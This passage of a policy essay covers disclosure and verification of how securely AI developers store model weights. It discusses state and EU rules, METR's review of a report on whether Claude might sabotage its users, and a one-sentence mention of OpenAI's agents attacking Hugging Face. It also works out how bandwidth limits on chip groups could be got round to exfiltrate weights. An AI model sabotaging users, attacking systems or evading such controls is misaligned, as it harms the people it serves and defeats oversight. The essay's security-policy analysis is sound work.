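New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Illinois's law largely tracks those of California and New York, so the New York duty probably covers unreleased weights in similar terms. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours and file a statement with the state's financial regulator. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents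 as the company's identity, contact details and, for privately held companies, ownership, none of which would reveal a storage site. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority, which might let regulators ask for more without a new law.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by requesting documents and information. The Commission could request the registry of weight locations that the EU's code of practice recommends, which would give it much of what it needs to calculate a coverage share.

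The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and six companies had signed it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms are general, and a company could probably meet them without counting the copies of its model weights.

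### What METR's review suggests about secrecy

A developer has good reasons to keep some security details private, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement about what to withhold. One solution is to let an independent reviewer read everything and comment publicly on the omissions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), after reading the full version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. The review wasn't about weight security, but the same method would work there.

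Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged the cuts by four criteria: what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reason was right, whether the cut fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found all five cuts reasonable but had some minor objections. One passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The missing text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

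The last criterion would be the most useful for a coverage figure. A developer might publish a share above 90 percent but withhold the list of sites and, as Anthropic did in its August report, the caveats to some of its controls. A reviewer who had read everything could then state publicly whether the withheld material casts doubt on the figure, without describing any weaknesses.

METR also learned things that no redaction would have shown to exist. For example, Anthropic told it privately that an automated scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the model's training environments. METR said that this added some uncertainty, but that a basic human review of the unscanned environments had substantially reduced it. A reviewer should likewise ask whether ungraded storage sites differ from graded ones, since contractors and old backups are likely to be overrepresented among the ungraded sites.

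Reviews like this depend on the developer's goodwill. METR could only assess what Anthropic showed it, and it didn't judge whether each item shared in private correspondence should have been in the report. Funding from the developer can also make a reviewer less independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Outside funding would make an audit more convincing, but the auditor would still need the developer to grant access.

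### A band, a table and a full report

Exact percentages can reveal more than a developer intends. A coverage share by sites of 63.6 percent suggests that 7 of 11 sites pass, because few other small site counts give that figure. If it changes to 70 percent (7 of 10) a month later while the share by copies barely moves, a reader could guess that the developer dropped one small, weak site. An attacker who followed the updates might learn when sites open and close.

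Publishing a band avoids most of this. The developer in the ten-site example could report that between 80 and 95 percent of its copies and between 50 and 80 percent of its sites meet SL3. The bands should be the same for every developer, so that none can choose bands that make its results look better. A figure of 100 percent needs its own band, because a thief needs only one site that falls short.

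| Format | What it would contain | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public band | Ranges for copies and sites, with the model, date, adequate level and auditor | Readers can compare developers and follow progress | Can conceal one very weak site |
| Confidential table for regulators | Sites and copies at each level, ungraded sites and the weakest-site level | Regulators can apply their own adequate level and order inspections | A leak would help thieves, and regulators need expert staff |
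| Full report to the board | Named sites and hosts, failed controls, and the cost and date of each repair | Directors can pay for repairs or drop a host | Nobody outside the company can check it |

The weakest-site level is the most awkward figure to publish. It is the best warning that a high coverage share may be misleading, but publishing "SL1" would also alert thieves to the existence of an easy target. A developer could give the level to the regulator immediately and publish it after fixing the site, with a deadline for publication.

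A regulator's table doesn't need addresses, because numbered sites are enough for most purposes and the developer can reveal a location when an inspector is about to visit. Illinois's law already has some of the necessary provisions. It exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. It also requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the full text for five years.

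The board's report is the most likely to lead to repairs, because directors control the budget. It shouldn't be the only report, because the directors of a company racing its competitors may prefer new computing capacity to safer storage. All three documents should come from the same table, and an auditor should confirm that the public band matches it. Otherwise a board might read about a contractor with three poorly guarded copies while the public reads only about the campuses.

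### Keeping the weights in a few places

Many of these difficulties shrink if the developer has fewer sites. An inspector who can make 10 visits can see only a quarter of 40 sites, but can visit each of four sites at least twice. An outsider can then check the weakest-site level. The risk of theft may fall as well. If each site has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing a copy and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33 percent with 40 sites and 4 percent with four. The benefit would be somewhat smaller in practice, because thieves would concentrate on the remaining sites.

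*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping a model's weights at a few sites to help countries monitor how the model is used. This would also make a coverage figure easier to check.

The same work proposes limiting the connections of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text but too slow to join a large training run. The limit is meant to prevent secret training, but it would also hinder theft of the weights. At 16 chips per copy, 128 chips can run eight copies of the trillion-weight model. If each copy produces 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group needs about half a million bits per second to send its answers. Sending out the two-terabyte model file at that speed would take almost a year.

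However, a large site would contain many such groups. If it ran 625 copies in 78 groups and an intruder controlled every group, each group could send out a different part of the file, and the intruder would have the whole model in less than five days. The limit helps most when taking over one group doesn't give an intruder control of the rest.

Confining the weights to four sites also has drawbacks for the developer. Distant users wait longer for answers, and a fire or power cut at one site can take out a quarter of the service. A popular public model would probably need more than four sites, while a model used only by the developer's own staff could manage with one or two.

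Inspectors could confirm that the four declared sites were secure, but they couldn't rule out an undeclared fifth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Tracking chips would make it harder to run an undeclared copy of the weights on a large scale. But storing a copy on a disk requires no AI chips, so tracking them wouldn't reveal the copy until somebody tried to use it.
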